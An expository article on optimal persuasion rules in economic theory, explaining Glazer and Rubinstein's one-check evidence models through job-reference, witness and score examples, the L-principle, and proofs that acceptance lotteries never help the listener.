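# Optimal persuasion rules for a listener who can verify only one piece of evidence

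## The listener's problem and how to set it up

In economic theory, a persuasion problem arises when one party knows the facts and wants a request granted, but the party who must answer can check only some of those facts. The usual example is a worker who applies for a position and tells the employer about two similar jobs she has held. The employer wants to hire her only if her record over the two jobs was good enough, but he has time to interview only one of her former employers. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, posed the problem using this case and similar ones. In one, a judge can investigate only one of two witnesses whose testimonies, according to the suspect's lawyer, contradict each other. In another, an investigator can verify only one of two medical procedures that a doctor says he carried out correctly. In each case, they asked which rule for granting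 the request, fixed in advance, leads to the fewest wrong decisions.

The worker is the speaker, who wants a yes whatever the facts are. The employer is the listener, who wants to say yes only when the request is justified. A state is a full description of the facts, such as "good record in the first job, bad record in the second", and only the speaker knows the true state. Each record is an aspect of the state, meaning a component that the listener can check separately. A fully informed listener would say yes in the accept states, written A, and no in the reject states, written R. A persuasion rule is the listener's plan for what to check and when to accept, and he announces it before the speaker says anything.

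### Writing the problem down

Glazer and Rubinstein also use a simpler version of the job case, in which each of the worker's two records is either good or bad, giving four possible states. The employer wants to hire only a worker with two good records. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

| State (first job, second job) | Right answer | Probability | What the worker can prove |
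|---|---|---|---|
| good, good | accept | 0.4 | good at the first firm, or good at the second |
| good, bad | reject | 0.1 | good at the first firm, or bad at the second |
| bad, good | reject | 0.2 | bad at the first firm, or good at the second |
| bad, bad | reject | 0.3 | bad at the first firm, or bad at the second |

Each state must include enough detail to determine the right answer. If the employer also cares whether the worker left on good terms, that is a third aspect, and the table needs twice as many rows. The probabilities are the listener's beliefs before he hears anything, and the aspects need not be independent. In the table, a worker with a good record at the first firm usually has a good record at the second (0.4 against 0.1), which will affect the choice of whom to call.

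The last column needs the most care. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) describes it in general form. Each state x has a set σ(x) of statements that the speaker can make there, and making a statement s proves that the true state is one where s is available. Evidence in this sense need not be a document. In an example from *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (Sher, 2014), an interviewer asks how an applicant would program a certain task. An unqualified applicant has no answer, so a good answer is a statement available only in some states.

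A speaker may be able to prove something when it is true but unable to prove its absence when it is false. For example, a worker can show a licence if she has one, but she has no way to prove that she lacks one. The evidence in the job table can prove either case, since a call to a former employer reveals a bad record as readily as a good one. These two kinds of evidence therefore require different sets σ(x).

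The modeller decides what counts as a piece of evidence, so the limit to one piece is less restrictive than it sounds. If the speaker has time to present two facts, each pair of facts becomes a single statement. One of the 2006 examples has five facts, each equally likely to favour the speaker or not, and a listener who wants to accept when at least three of them do. The speaker's statement can be any set of up to two favourable facts, including the empty set, which amounts to silence.

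### The error probability

The listener makes a mistake if he accepts in a reject state or rejects in an accept state. We have to predict what the speaker will do under a rule to calculate how often it leads to either mistake.

Take a rule f that assigns to each statement s a probability f(s) of acceptance. In state x the speaker goes through the statements in σ(x) and makes the one with the highest f(s). Her chance of getting a yes is

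α(f, x) = max f(s), taken over all s in σ(x).

The listener's error in state x is μ(x) = 1 − α(f, x) if x belongs to A, and μ(x) = α(f, x) if x belongs to R. Weighting each state by its probability p(x) gives the error probability of the rule:

m(f) = Σ p(x) μ(x), summed over all states.

An optimal rule minimizes m(f). If several statements give the speaker the same highest chance of acceptance, she may pick any of them without changing the error.

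The maximum in the first formula represents the speaker's best reply to the rule. Without it, the measure would miss errors caused by lying. The rule "hire anyone who says that both records were good" would never fail if workers told the truth. But every worker wants the job, so every worker says it, and the employer wrongly hires in all three reject states, which have a total probability of 0.6. The next table compares this rule with some others, using the probabilities above.

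| Rule | Good, good | Good, bad | Bad, good | Bad, bad | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire on the worker's word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hire nobody | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Hire on a good reference from either firm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Hire on a good reference from the second firm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Toss a coin for which firm to call, hire if the reference is good | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0.15 |
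| Hire on a good reference from the first firm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The best of these rules ignores the second firm and is three times better than letting the worker choose her referee. The restriction hurts only a worker whose single good record is at the second firm. A worker with two good records is unaffected, because in accept states the speaker and the listener want the same outcome and she will supply whatever evidence the rule requires, if she has it.

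So far both mistakes have counted equally. If one is worse, the listener weights an error in state x by c(x) and minimizes Σ p(x) c(x) μ(x). Glazer and Rubinstein point out in both papers that their analysis still holds, since c(x)p(x) replaces p(x), but the best rule may well change. Suppose a bad hire costs the employer five times as much as a missed good one. Relying on the first firm then has an expected loss of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, while hiring nobody still has an expected loss of 0.4, so of the six rules in the table the employer should now prefer to hire nobody.

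The formula does not include the speaker's welfare. This is a choice about whose interests to serve, and rules that tie under the formula can differ a good deal for the speaker. In one of the 2004 examples, each of two aspects takes a value from 1 to 5, all 25 states are equally likely, and the listener wants to accept when the values add up to 6, 8 or 10. He can demand to see a 5, or he can hear a claim about both values and check one of them at random. The error probability is 8/25 under either rule, but the listener accepts with probability 9/25 under the demand and 17/25 under the random check.

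### Who picks the evidence

The 2004 and 2006 models differ in the order of moves, and through it in who selects the fact that comes to light.

| | 2004 model | 2006 model |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's opening | an unverified claim about the state | proof of one statement of her choice |
| Listener's reply | picks at most one aspect to check, then accepts or rejects | accepts or rejects |
| Who selects the evidence | the listener | the speaker |
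| What the listener may randomize | which aspect to check | whether to accept, given the statement |

In the 2004 model, the worker might open with "I did well in both jobs". The employer's rule then sets the probabilities of calling the first firm, calling the second, and deciding without a call. The rule also fixes in advance which answers from each firm lead to hiring, so the decision is not random once the employer has heard the reference. In the 2006 model, the worker brings one reference, and the employer may respond by hiring her with any probability from 0 to 1, such as 30 percent.

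Sher treats the two arrangements in one framework and supplies names for them. Under a static rule the speaker chooses one piece of evidence to show and the listener then decides. Under a dynamic rule the speaker first makes an unverified claim about the state, and the listener then chooses, perhaps at random, which evidence to ask for. In Sher's version the listener either turns the speaker down at once or requests one item that she has claimed to possess, and he accepts exactly when she produces it. If g(z, s) is the probability that he requests statement s after the claim z, the speaker in state x can expect

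α(g, x) = max Σ g(z, s), summed over the statements s available in both z and x,

where she takes the maximum over all claims z that she might make. In words, she looks for the claim that gives her the best chance of a request she can meet. A worker with one good record who claims two, and whose employer tosses a coin between the firms, meets the request half the time, which is where the halves in the table of rules come from. The errors μ(x) and the total then follow as before.

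When there are two aspects and one check, it makes no mathematical difference whether the listener looks up an item or the speaker produces it on request. Sher proves that a longer or more elaborate exchange does no better for the listener than the best rule of this simple form, as long as it gives the speaker no more opportunities to present evidence.

A rule is deterministic if it involves no lottery of either kind, and the two protocols are equivalent for deterministic rules. If the worker can predict which firm the employer will call after each possible claim, she chooses the call by choosing her claim, and could bring the reference herself with the same result. The models therefore differ only when rules involve chance. A lottery over acceptance never helps the listener in the yes-or-no problem, but a random choice of which fact to check sometimes does.

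### What the set-up takes for granted

The speaker wants acceptance in every state and cares about nothing else. For example, a worker wants to be hired even for a job she cannot do. The speaker's behaviour is therefore easy to predict, but her choice of words cannot by itself separate the good cases from the bad.

The speaker cannot forge evidence, so in state x she can produce only what is in σ(x). Genuine evidence can still be inconclusive. A worker with one good record and one bad one can offer a genuine good reference, and the listener's difficulty comes entirely from cases like this. The model also assumes that evidence is perfectly accurate. As *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* observes, this assumption is implicit in modelling evidence as a set of statements that depends on the state. The table above therefore excludes a former employer who confuses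 two members of staff, unless the modeller includes that confusion in the states.

The only penalty a speaker faces for lying is that the listener may reject her request. Glazer and Rubinstein state in their 2004 paper that the listener cannot deter a speaker from cheating, and they expect the speaker always to claim that her request is justified. A worker in a reject state who exaggerates and is caught is no worse off than if she had confessed. This assumption fails if the listener can fine a liar or will meet her again, and the error probabilities computed under it will then tend to be too pessimistic.

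Finally, the listener has commitment, meaning that he can bind himself to the rule before he hears the speaker. If he has announced that only the first firm counts, he does not reconsider when a worker arrives with a glowing letter from the second. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a concern for reputation might hold him to his word, and in 2006 they describe a fictitious designer who sets the rules before the conversation starts. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, compare this timing with the alternative, in which the listener decides only after seeing the evidence. In the 2006 model, a listener with an optimal rule can do equally well without commitment.

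### Cheap talk and designed information

The better-known cheap-talk model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) looks similar to the persuasion problem but rests on different assumptions. An informed sender sends a message that the receiver cannot verify, and some information still gets through because their interests partly agree. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences come closer together. By contrast, a speaker who wants a yes in every state would send whichever message brought acceptance most often, whatever the facts were, so without evidence her words would tell the listener nothing. The persuasion problem adds a single verifiable fact and changes the question from what the parties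 will do in equilibrium to what rule the listener should adopt.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) let the sender, rather than the listener, design the rules. Their prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth is, but he knows no more than the judge when he chooses an investigation, and the law requires him to report its full outcome. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. The judge understands this and is just willing to convict on an incriminating result, so she convicts 60 percent of the time. Kamenica (2019) describes this approach as giving the sender more commitment power than other models of communication do. In the job case, the sender has no commitment power. The worker already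 knows her record and may withhold the unfavorable half, and the employer sets the terms.

### A chosen fact is not a random sample

When setting up such a problem, it is easy to mistake a fact that an interested speaker selected for one that came up by chance. Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate this in the 2006 paper with an election among ten voters. Someone who knows all ten opinions tells you that voters a, d and g support candidate A. If she is a friend in ordinary conversation, you will probably assume that she picked three people who represent the majority, and conclude that A is likely to win. That inference relies on what the philosopher Paul Grice called the cooperative principle, by which listeners interpret a remark by assuming that the speaker shares their aims. The same words are weak evidence if they come from someone who would argue for A regardless of the truth, because she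 will have searched for three supporters.

Three supporters named by an advocate are weak evidence that A has at least six of the ten votes. Suppose each voter has a 50 percent chance of supporting A, independently of the others. Before anyone speaks, the chance that A has at least six votes is about 38 percent. If you draw three voters at random and all three support A, the chance rises to about 77 percent. But an advocate can name three supporters whenever three exist, which is the case about 95 percent of the time. If she picks them at random from A's supporters, hearing their names raises the chance only to about 40 percent.

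The listener can recover most of the information lost to the speaker's selection by choosing the evidence himself. If he had said beforehand that he would listen only to news of voters a, d and g, the same three names would have justified the full 77 percent. In the job table, if the employer insists on a reference from the first firm and it is good, the worker has two good records with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent. That probability falls to 0.4/0.7, or about 57 percent, if the worker chooses which firm's good reference to offer.

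## Choosing the facts that should persuade

An employer who rules out lotteries has only to decide which references are good enough. This holds for every deterministic rule with two aspects, however long the conversation before the check, and Glazer and Rubinstein give the reason in their 2004 paper. For each claim that the speaker might make, a deterministic rule fixes which aspect the listener checks and which values of it will satisfy him. Collect every value of the first aspect that would satisfy him after some claim or other, and call this set V₁. Do the same for the second aspect, and call the set V₂. A speaker whose first value lies in V₁ can find a claim that leads to acceptance, and so can a speaker whose second value lies in V₂. If neither of her values is in its set, nothing she says will help. The listener therefore accepts in state (x₁, x₂) exactly when

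x₁ ∈ V₁ or x₂ ∈ V₂.

V₁ and V₂ are the sets of persuasive facts. The best rule in the job table is to hire on a good reference from the first firm, so V₁ = {good} and V₂ is empty. Hiring on the worker's word is the rule with every value in both sets. A single check cannot establish two facts, so the listener cannot replace "or" with "and" in the condition above, though he might well prefer to. He therefore wrongly rejects in any accept state where neither value is in its set, and wrongly accepts in any reject state where at least one value is. Adding a value to a set can only reduce wrong rejections and increase wrong acceptances.

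The job example allows only 16 pairs of sets, so we can try them all. With five possible values for each aspect there are 1,024 pairs, and with twenty there are about a trillion. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) shows that the listener's best choice of persuasive evidence is hard to compute in general. It therefore helps to know when a pair of sets can be improved, and when no rule of any kind could do better.

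### A pass mark for two scores

Suppose the speaker has performed two tasks and wants to persuade the listener that her average performance was better than the population's. Her score in each task is the proportion of people who did worse than her, so each score is uniform on [0, 1]. The two scores, x₁ and x₂, are independent. The listener wants to accept her claim when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, but the speaker can show him only one score.

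A score above 1/2 is better than average, so the listener might accept any speaker who shows one. He would then never reject a deserving speaker, because two scores that add up to 1 or more cannot both be below 1/2. But he would also accept a speaker with scores of 0.6 and 0.1. His mistakes fill two triangles on the unit square, one where x₁ is above 1/2 and the sum is below 1, and its mirror image for x₂. Each has area 1/8, so the error probability is 1/4. It would be the same if he ignored the speaker and always checked whether the first score is at least 1/2.

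Now suppose that he raises the pass mark to some z between 1/2 and 1, the same for both tasks. He wrongly accepts when one score is at least z and the sum is below 1, which happens in two triangles with legs of length 1 − z. He wrongly rejects when both scores are below z but their sum is at least 1. These states form a triangle with corners at (z, z), (1 − z, z) and (z, 1 − z), whose legs have length 2z − 1. Adding the three areas gives the error probability:

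e(z) = (2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)².

| Pass mark z | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 2/3 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The derivative of e(z) is 2(2z − 1) − 2(1 − z) = 6z − 4, which is zero at z = 2/3. The error probability there is 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6. Lowering the pass mark below 1/2 increases the error probability, since it admits more undeserving speakers and there are no wrong rejections left to prevent.

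A small increase in the pass mark from 1/2 prevents far more wrong acceptances than it causes wrong rejections. Raising it to 0.51 adds only 0.0002 to the probability of a wrong rejection and takes 0.0099 off the probability of a wrong acceptance. A deserving speaker is rejected as a result only if both of her scores are between 0.49 and 0.51. An undeserving speaker, whose scores sum to less than 1, is rejected as a result if her better score is between 0.50 and 0.51, however low the other is.

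The listener could also set different marks z₁ and z₂ for the two tasks. If they add up to at least 1, the error probability becomes

(z₁ + z₂ − 1)²/2 + (1 − z₁)²/2 + (1 − z₂)²/2.

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 2z₁ + z₂ = 2 and z₁ + 2z₂ = 2, so both marks should be 2/3. In the job example, by contrast, the employer did best by ignoring one of the firms.

### Why a score of 0.6 should fail

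A score of 0.6 is above average, and it would be good evidence if the listener had picked the task himself. The speaker deserves a yes if her other score is at least 0.4, which would then have probability 0.6. But if the speaker shows the better of her two scores, the other is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6, and the probability that it reaches 0.4 is only one third.

Glazer and Rubinstein made the general comparison in 2006. If t is the better of the two scores, the other is uniform between 0 and t, and the speaker deserves a yes with probability (2t − 1)/t. This probability exceeds one half exactly when t is above 2/3, so a pass mark of 2/3 accounts for the speaker's choice of which score to show.

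The listener therefore rejects some deserving speakers. He rejects one with 0.6 in both tasks, a total of 1.2, but accepts one with 0.7 and 0.1. He cannot fix this by accepting 0.6, because he would then also have to accept everyone with a 0.6 and a poor second score, and these speakers outnumber those with 0.6 in both.

A speaker might also have reasons to hold back her best fact. In *Selected Facts*, Antic and Chakraborty (2022) study the case where the speaker, rather than the listener, designs how she selects her facts. They also consider a speaker who cannot commit to a design and a listener who accepts if the average of several values is high enough. In the equilibrium that is best for this speaker, she does not always reveal the strongest fact in her favour, and the listener has to allow that she may be understating her case. A listener who expects this could not infer from a score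 of 0.6 that the other score was lower.

However, the case for leaving 0.6 out of the persuasive set requires no assumption about how an unsuccessful speaker behaves. Suppose the listener keeps the pass mark of 2/3 for the second task and considers adding a first-task score of 0.6 to the set. This matters only if the speaker's second score is below 2/3, since otherwise she can already get a yes. She deserves a yes if her second score is between 0.4 and 2/3, an interval of length 0.27, and does not deserve one if it is below 0.4, an interval of length 0.4. Adding 0.6 would therefore create more mistakes than it corrected. For a first-task score of 0.7, the corresponding lengths are 0.37 and 0.3, so it belongs in the set.

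### Testing one fact at a time

The same comparison works for any finite problem with two aspects. Take a value s of the first aspect, and look only at the states where x₁ = s and the second value is not in V₂. In these states, s by itself decides whether the speaker can get a yes. If the accept states among them are less likely than the reject states, the listener should remove s from V₁. If s is not in V₁ and the accept states are more likely, he should add it. A pair of sets can therefore be the best deterministic rule only if

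P(x₁ = s, x₂ ∉ V₂, accept state) ≥ P(x₁ = s, x₂ ∉ V₂, reject state) for every s in V₁,

with the inequality reversed for every s outside V₁, and the same conditions for V₂. This is Proposition 4 in the 2004 paper. The proof is the argument just given: removing s affects no state where x₁ has another value, and no state where the speaker can show a persuasive second value instead.

In the job example, the test shows why a good reference can be worthless. Once the employer accepts a good reference from the first firm, a good reference from the second changes the outcome only for workers with a bad record at the first. None of them deserves the job, so the employer should not count the second firm's reference.

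Antic and Chakraborty recount a related result by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, in which a speaker has several signals, each favourable or unfavourable, and can reveal only one. The listener benefits from limiting the speaker's discretion over which signal to reveal. He may, for example, put the signals in an arbitrary order and infer from the one she reveals that all the earlier ones were unfavourable. Any order helps him, even if the signals are equally informative.

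A rule can pass the test without being optimal. Hiring on a good reference from the second firm also passes. Under that rule, accepting a good reference from the first firm as well would change the outcome only for workers with a bad record at the second, so by the test it should stay off the list. Yet the rule's error probability is 0.2, twice that of relying on the first firm. If the employer adds the first firm to his list, the error probability rises to 0.3, and if he drops the second firm and hires nobody, it rises to 0.4. To reach 0.1, he has to add the first firm and drop the second at the same time.

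Glazer and Rubinstein's counterexample uses the case of the two witnesses. Suppose each testimony can take one of four values, all 16 combinations are equally likely, and the judge wants to release the suspect only if the two values differ. Because the combinations are equally likely, we can count mistakes instead of adding probabilities.

| Persuasive values for both witnesses | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Mistakes |
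|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | (1, 2), (2, 1) | (3, 3), (4, 4) | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | none | (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) | 3 |

The rule with two persuasive values passes the test. Adding the value 2 for the first witness would change the outcome in (2, 1), where the judge should release the suspect, and in (2, 2), where he should not. This is a tie, so the test permits him to leave 2 out. But if he adds it anyway, also adding the value 2 for the second witness changes the outcome only in (1, 2), where release is right. Adding both values brings the number of mistakes down to 3. The test doesn't detect this improvement because it applies to one value at a time, with the other set fixed.

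### The L-principle

Comparing rules one by one can show that a rule is bad, but proving a rule optimal this way requires comparing it with every other rule. Glazer and Rubinstein instead look for mistakes that the listener must make under any rule.

In the job example, one worker has good records at both firms and deserves the job, a second has a good record only at the first firm, and a third has one only at the second. If the employer hires the deserving worker after checking one firm, the undeserving worker with a good record at that firm could pass the same check. The employer must therefore either reject the deserving worker or give one of the others a chance of being hired.

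In general, an L consists of an accept state (i, j) and two reject states (i, s) and (t, j), each of which shares one value with the accept state. If we draw the states on a grid, the accept state is the corner of the letter and the reject states are the ends of its two arms. The L-principle states that under any rule the errors in the three states add up to at least 1:

μ(i, j) + μ(i, s) + μ(t, j) ≥ 1.

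To prove it, take the claim that gives the speaker in state (i, j) her best chance of a yes. Following this claim, let

- a₀ be the probability that the listener accepts without checking anything;
- a₁ be the probability that he checks the first aspect and accepts if he finds i;
- a₂ be the probability that he checks the second aspect and accepts if he finds j.

In state (i, j), the speaker gets a yes with probability a₀ + a₁ + a₂, so the error there is 1 − a₀ − a₁ − a₂. In the reject state (i, s), she can make the same claim, and a check of the first aspect would still reveal i. She therefore gets a yes, which is an error, with probability at least a₀ + a₁. Likewise, the error in state (t, j) is at least a₀ + a₂. The three errors sum to at least 1 + a₀, which is at least 1.

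The proof does not depend on how likely the states are, or on whether the listener uses a lottery to decide what to check, so it applies to the job example. The three workers have probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Their errors add up to at least 1, and each error is weighted by a probability of at least 0.1, so no rule can have an error probability below 0.1. Hiring on a good reference from the first firm achieves exactly 0.1. The coin toss between the two firms also keeps the sum of the three errors down to 1, but half of that error is on the worker whose only good record is at the second firm, and she is twice as common as the worker whose only good record is at the first.

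The same bound works when a bad hire counts five times as much as a missed good one. The three weights are then 0.4, 0.5 and 1, so no rule can have an expected loss below 0.4, and hiring nobody is the best of all rules, not just the six in the earlier table.

### The general form

In 2006, Glazer and Rubinstein extended the principle to evidence of any kind, so a state no longer needs to have separate aspects. An L now consists of an accept state x and a set T of reject states, where every statement available in x is also available in some state in T. The errors in x and in all the states of T again add up to at least 1.

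The proof for a static rule f starts with the speaker in state x, whose best available statement persuades the listener with probability α(f, x). The error in x is therefore 1 − α(f, x). The same statement is available in some state in T, so the error there is at least α(f, x). These two errors add up to at least 1, and the errors in the other states of T cannot be negative, so the total error across x and T is at least 1.

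An L can have more than three members. In the earlier example, the speaker needs at least three favourable facts out of five and can present only two. If facts 1, 2 and 3 are favourable, she can present 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. She can also present 1 and 2 in the reject state where only those two facts are favourable, and each of the other pairs has a matching reject state. The accept state and these three reject states form an L with four members, and the listener must make at least one full mistake among them.

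Sher proves that the principle also holds for any dynamic rule. For any request that the speaker in state x could meet, someone in T could make the same claim and meet it too, so the chances of success in T must add up to at least hers. He also corrects an omission in the 2004 paper, which mentioned only L's with two reject states when it extended the principle to three or more aspects. Suppose a worker has held three jobs and the employer wants good records from all three but can call only one firm. Three workers with one good record each, all at different firms, can together supply every reference that the deserving worker could. They form an L with her, although each differs from her at two firms. Sher's correction adds constraints that every rule must satisfy, but he also shows that the L's do not always capture every limit on a dynamic rule.

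### Counting L's that do not overlap

Under any rule, the errors in the states of an L add up to at least 1. If we can find H L's, no two of which share a state, the total is at least H. With N equally likely states, the error probability of any rule is therefore at least H/N, so a rule that makes only H mistakes is optimal.

In one example, two aspects each have a value from 1 to 5, all 25 states are equally likely, and the listener wants to accept when the values add up to at least 7. If he insists on seeing a 5, he wrongly rejects (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 4) and wrongly accepts (1, 5) and (5, 1), a total of 5 mistakes. The grid below contains five L's that do not overlap. A marks an accept state, R marks a reject state, and states with the same number belong to the same L.

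| Second value | First value 1 | First value 2 | First value 3 | First value 4 | First value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | R1 | A1 | A | A | A |
| 4 | R2 | R5 | A2 | A5 | A |
| 3 | R3 | R | R | A3 | A |
| 2 | R4 | R | R | R5 | A4 |
| 1 | R | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |

Every rule therefore makes at least five mistakes. Insisting on a 5 makes exactly five, so it is optimal, with an error probability of 1/5. Each of its mistakes falls in a different L. The same is true of any optimal rule here, because a second mistake in one of the L's, or a mistake in one of the ten remaining states, would bring the total above five.

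The optimal rule need not be unique. The listener could also accept a 4 in the first aspect and still require a 5 in the second. He would then correct his mistakes in (4, 3) and (4, 4) but make new ones in (4, 1) and (4, 2), so the total would remain 5. If he also accepted a 4 in the second aspect, he would make 6 mistakes.

Counting can also show that a check is worthless. Suppose that each of two testimonies has three possible values, all nine combinations are equally likely, and the judge wants to say yes only if the testimonies agree. If he always says no, he makes 3 mistakes. The nine states divide into three L's, each of which forces at least one mistake: (1, 1) with (1, 2) and (2, 1), (2, 2) with (2, 3) and (3, 2), and (3, 3) with (3, 1) and (1, 3). No rule can therefore make fewer than 3 mistakes, so the judge may as well not investigate either witness.

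The number of non-overlapping L's is sometimes lower than the number of mistakes any deterministic rule must make. In the four-value example, where the judge wants the testimonies to differ, every L contains two of the four states in which they agree. At most two L's can therefore avoid overlapping, which gives a lower bound of 2. The better rule in the table makes 3 mistakes, and no pair of persuasive sets does better. Suppose the judge correctly rejects when both values are i. For each of the other three values j, the states (i, j), (i, i) and (j, j) form an L, so he must make a mistake in (i, j) or in (j, j). These mistakes are all in different states, so he makes at least 3. If he never correctly rejects a matching pair, he makes a mistake in all four matching states. The expected number of mistakes falls to 2 only if he chooses at random which witness to investigate.

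### Proving that two-thirds is optimal

When scores vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, so the proof must match up whole regions instead of single points. Glazer and Rubinstein divide the unit square into nine equal squares and cut each diagonally into two triangles. Nine of the 18 triangles, in three groups of three, are enough for the proof.

Let u and v be numbers between 0 and 1/3. Each choice of u and v in the table gives an L.

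| Group | Accept state | Reject state with the same second score | Reject state with the same first score | Values of u and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3 + u, 1/3 + v) | (u, 1/3 + v) | (1/3 + u, v) | u + v ≥ 1/3 |
| 2 | (2/3 + u, 1/3 + v) | (u, 1/3 + v) | (2/3 + u, v) | u + v < 1/3 |
| 3 | (1/3 + u, 2/3 + v) | (u, 2/3 + v) | (1/3 + u, v) | u + v < 1/3 |

In group 1, for example, the scores in the accept state add up to 2/3 + u + v, which is at least 1. In both reject states, they add up to 1/3 + u + v, which is below 1 except at a single boundary point that has probability zero. Some expressions appear in two groups, but the conditions on u and v put them in different halves of the same small square, so no two L's overlap.

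As u and v vary, each accept state and each reject state in a group sweeps out a triangle of area 1/18. The errors in every L add up to at least 1, so the total error over the three triangles of a group is at least 1/18. The total over the three groups is therefore at least 3/18, or 1/6. The pass mark of 2/3 has this error probability, so no rule has a lower one.

The L-principle covers rules with either kind of lottery, so the result does too. The listener cannot reduce the error probability below 1/6 by accepting a score of 0.6 with some intermediate probability, or by asking for both scores and checking one at random. If he checks each score with probability 1/2, every undeserving speaker can claim a perfect score in one task, tell the truth about the other, and be accepted half the time, which brings the error probability back to 1/4.

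The L's also show what it would take to help the speaker who scored 0.6 in both tasks. She belongs to group 1, along with two undeserving speakers, one who scored 0.6 in the first task and about 0.27 in the second, and one with those scores reversed. The two undeserving speakers' chances of a yes from the listener must add up to at least hers.

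## Lotteries over acceptance

In 2006, Glazer and Rubinstein proved that leaving acceptance to chance never helps the listener in a finite yes-or-no problem where the speaker chooses what to show. He always has an optimal rule that answers each statement with a definite yes or no. For example, a listener with a pass mark of 2/3 rejects a score of 0.6 just as he rejects 0.1, although 0.6 is much better evidence. We have seen that, with two scores, accepting a 0.6 with a probability of, say, 30 percent would not help him.

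### Removing the lotteries one by one

Suppose a rule f accepts some statements with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In a finite problem, we can assume f uses only finitely many such probabilities, because the speaker needs only one best statement in each state. Let a be the lowest of them, and let b be the next lowest, or 1 if there is no other.

Let T be the set of statements that the listener accepts with probability a, and let Y be the set of states where the speaker's best statement earns her exactly a. Suppose the listener instead accepts the statements in T with a different probability t, between 0 and b, and changes nothing else.

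- In a state in Y, every statement outside T earns the speaker 0, because a was the lowest positive probability. Her chance of a yes becomes t.
- A speaker who could already get b or more still gets it, because t is no higher than b.
- A speaker whose best statement earned 0 has no statement in T, so her chance remains 0.

The change therefore affects only the states in Y, which contribute

(1 − t) P(Y ∩ A) + t P(Y ∩ R)

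to the error probability. This is a straight line in t, so its lowest point is at one of the two ends. If the accept states in Y are at least as likely as the reject states, the listener should raise the probability to b. Otherwise he should cut it to 0. The error probability does not rise in either case, and the rule has one intermediate probability fewer. He then repeats the step with the lowest one that remains, until there are none left. If he began with an optimal rule, he ends with an optimal deterministic rule.

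Suppose the employer in the job example hires with probability 0.8 after a good reference from the first firm, 0.5 after a good reference from the second, and 0.2 after a bad reference from either.

| Step | States in Y | Change | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.32 |
| 1 | bad, bad (reject, 0.3) | 0.2 becomes 0 | 0.26 |
| 2 | bad, good (reject, 0.2) | 0.5 becomes 0 | 0.16 |
| 3 | good, good (accept, 0.4) and good, bad (reject, 0.1) | 0.8 becomes 1 | 0.10 |

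The steps happen to lead to the best rule here, but they are not a method for finding it. If the employer starts with acceptance probabilities of 0.2 for a good reference from the first firm, 0.5 for a good reference from the second and 0 for bad references, he ends up relying on the second firm, with an error probability of 0.2.

When the accept and reject states in Y are equally likely, the line is flat, so every t between 0 and b does equally well. An optimal rule can therefore include a lottery, but the listener never needs one. The same proof works if some errors are worse than others.

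### Drawing the lottery in advance

There is another way to see why the lottery is useless. Suppose the listener draws a number u at random between 0 and 1 and accepts a statement s if f(s) is at least u. He then accepts s with probability f(s), as before. The speaker's best choice is the statement with the highest f(s), whatever u is, so the listener does no worse if he announces u before she speaks. After he announces it, his rule is deterministic.

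The error probability of f is therefore an average over deterministic rules, so at least one of those rules has an error probability no higher than the average. In the job example, the employer's draw selects one of four rules from the earlier comparison.

| Value of u | Resulting rule | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Hire everyone | 0.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Hire on a good reference from either firm | 0.3 |
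| 0.5 to 0.8 | Hire on a good reference from the first firm | 0.1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | Hire nobody | 0.4 |

The average is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, which is the 0.32 we started with. The employer would do better to skip the draw and use the third rule every time.

### Infinitely many states

An infinite problem may have no best rule of any kind. Suppose that in one accept state, with probability 1/2, the speaker can show any one of the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n there is also a reject state, with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, where she can show only document n. If the listener accepts only document n, his error probability is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Choosing a larger n always lowers this probability, but no rule brings it to zero.

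For infinite problems, Glazer and Rubinstein therefore prove that a deterministic rule can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error probability that any rules approach, with or without lotteries. For any margin ε > 0, some rule has an error probability within ε/2 of that limit. Rounding each of its acceptance probabilities down to a multiple of 1/n, where 1/n is less than ε/2, lowers each speaker's chance of acceptance by at most 1/n, so the error probability stays within ε of the limit. The rounded rule has finitely many acceptance probabilities, and the listener can remove the intermediate ones as before.

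Glazer and Rubinstein use this version in an example with three independent scores, each uniform between 0 and 1. The listener wants to accept if at least two of them are above 1/2, and the speaker can show only one. If the listener considers only the first score and accepts when it is above 1/2, his error probability is 1/4. Under this rule, a first score of 0.9 is no more persuasive than one of 0.6, and a second score of 0.9 has no effect.

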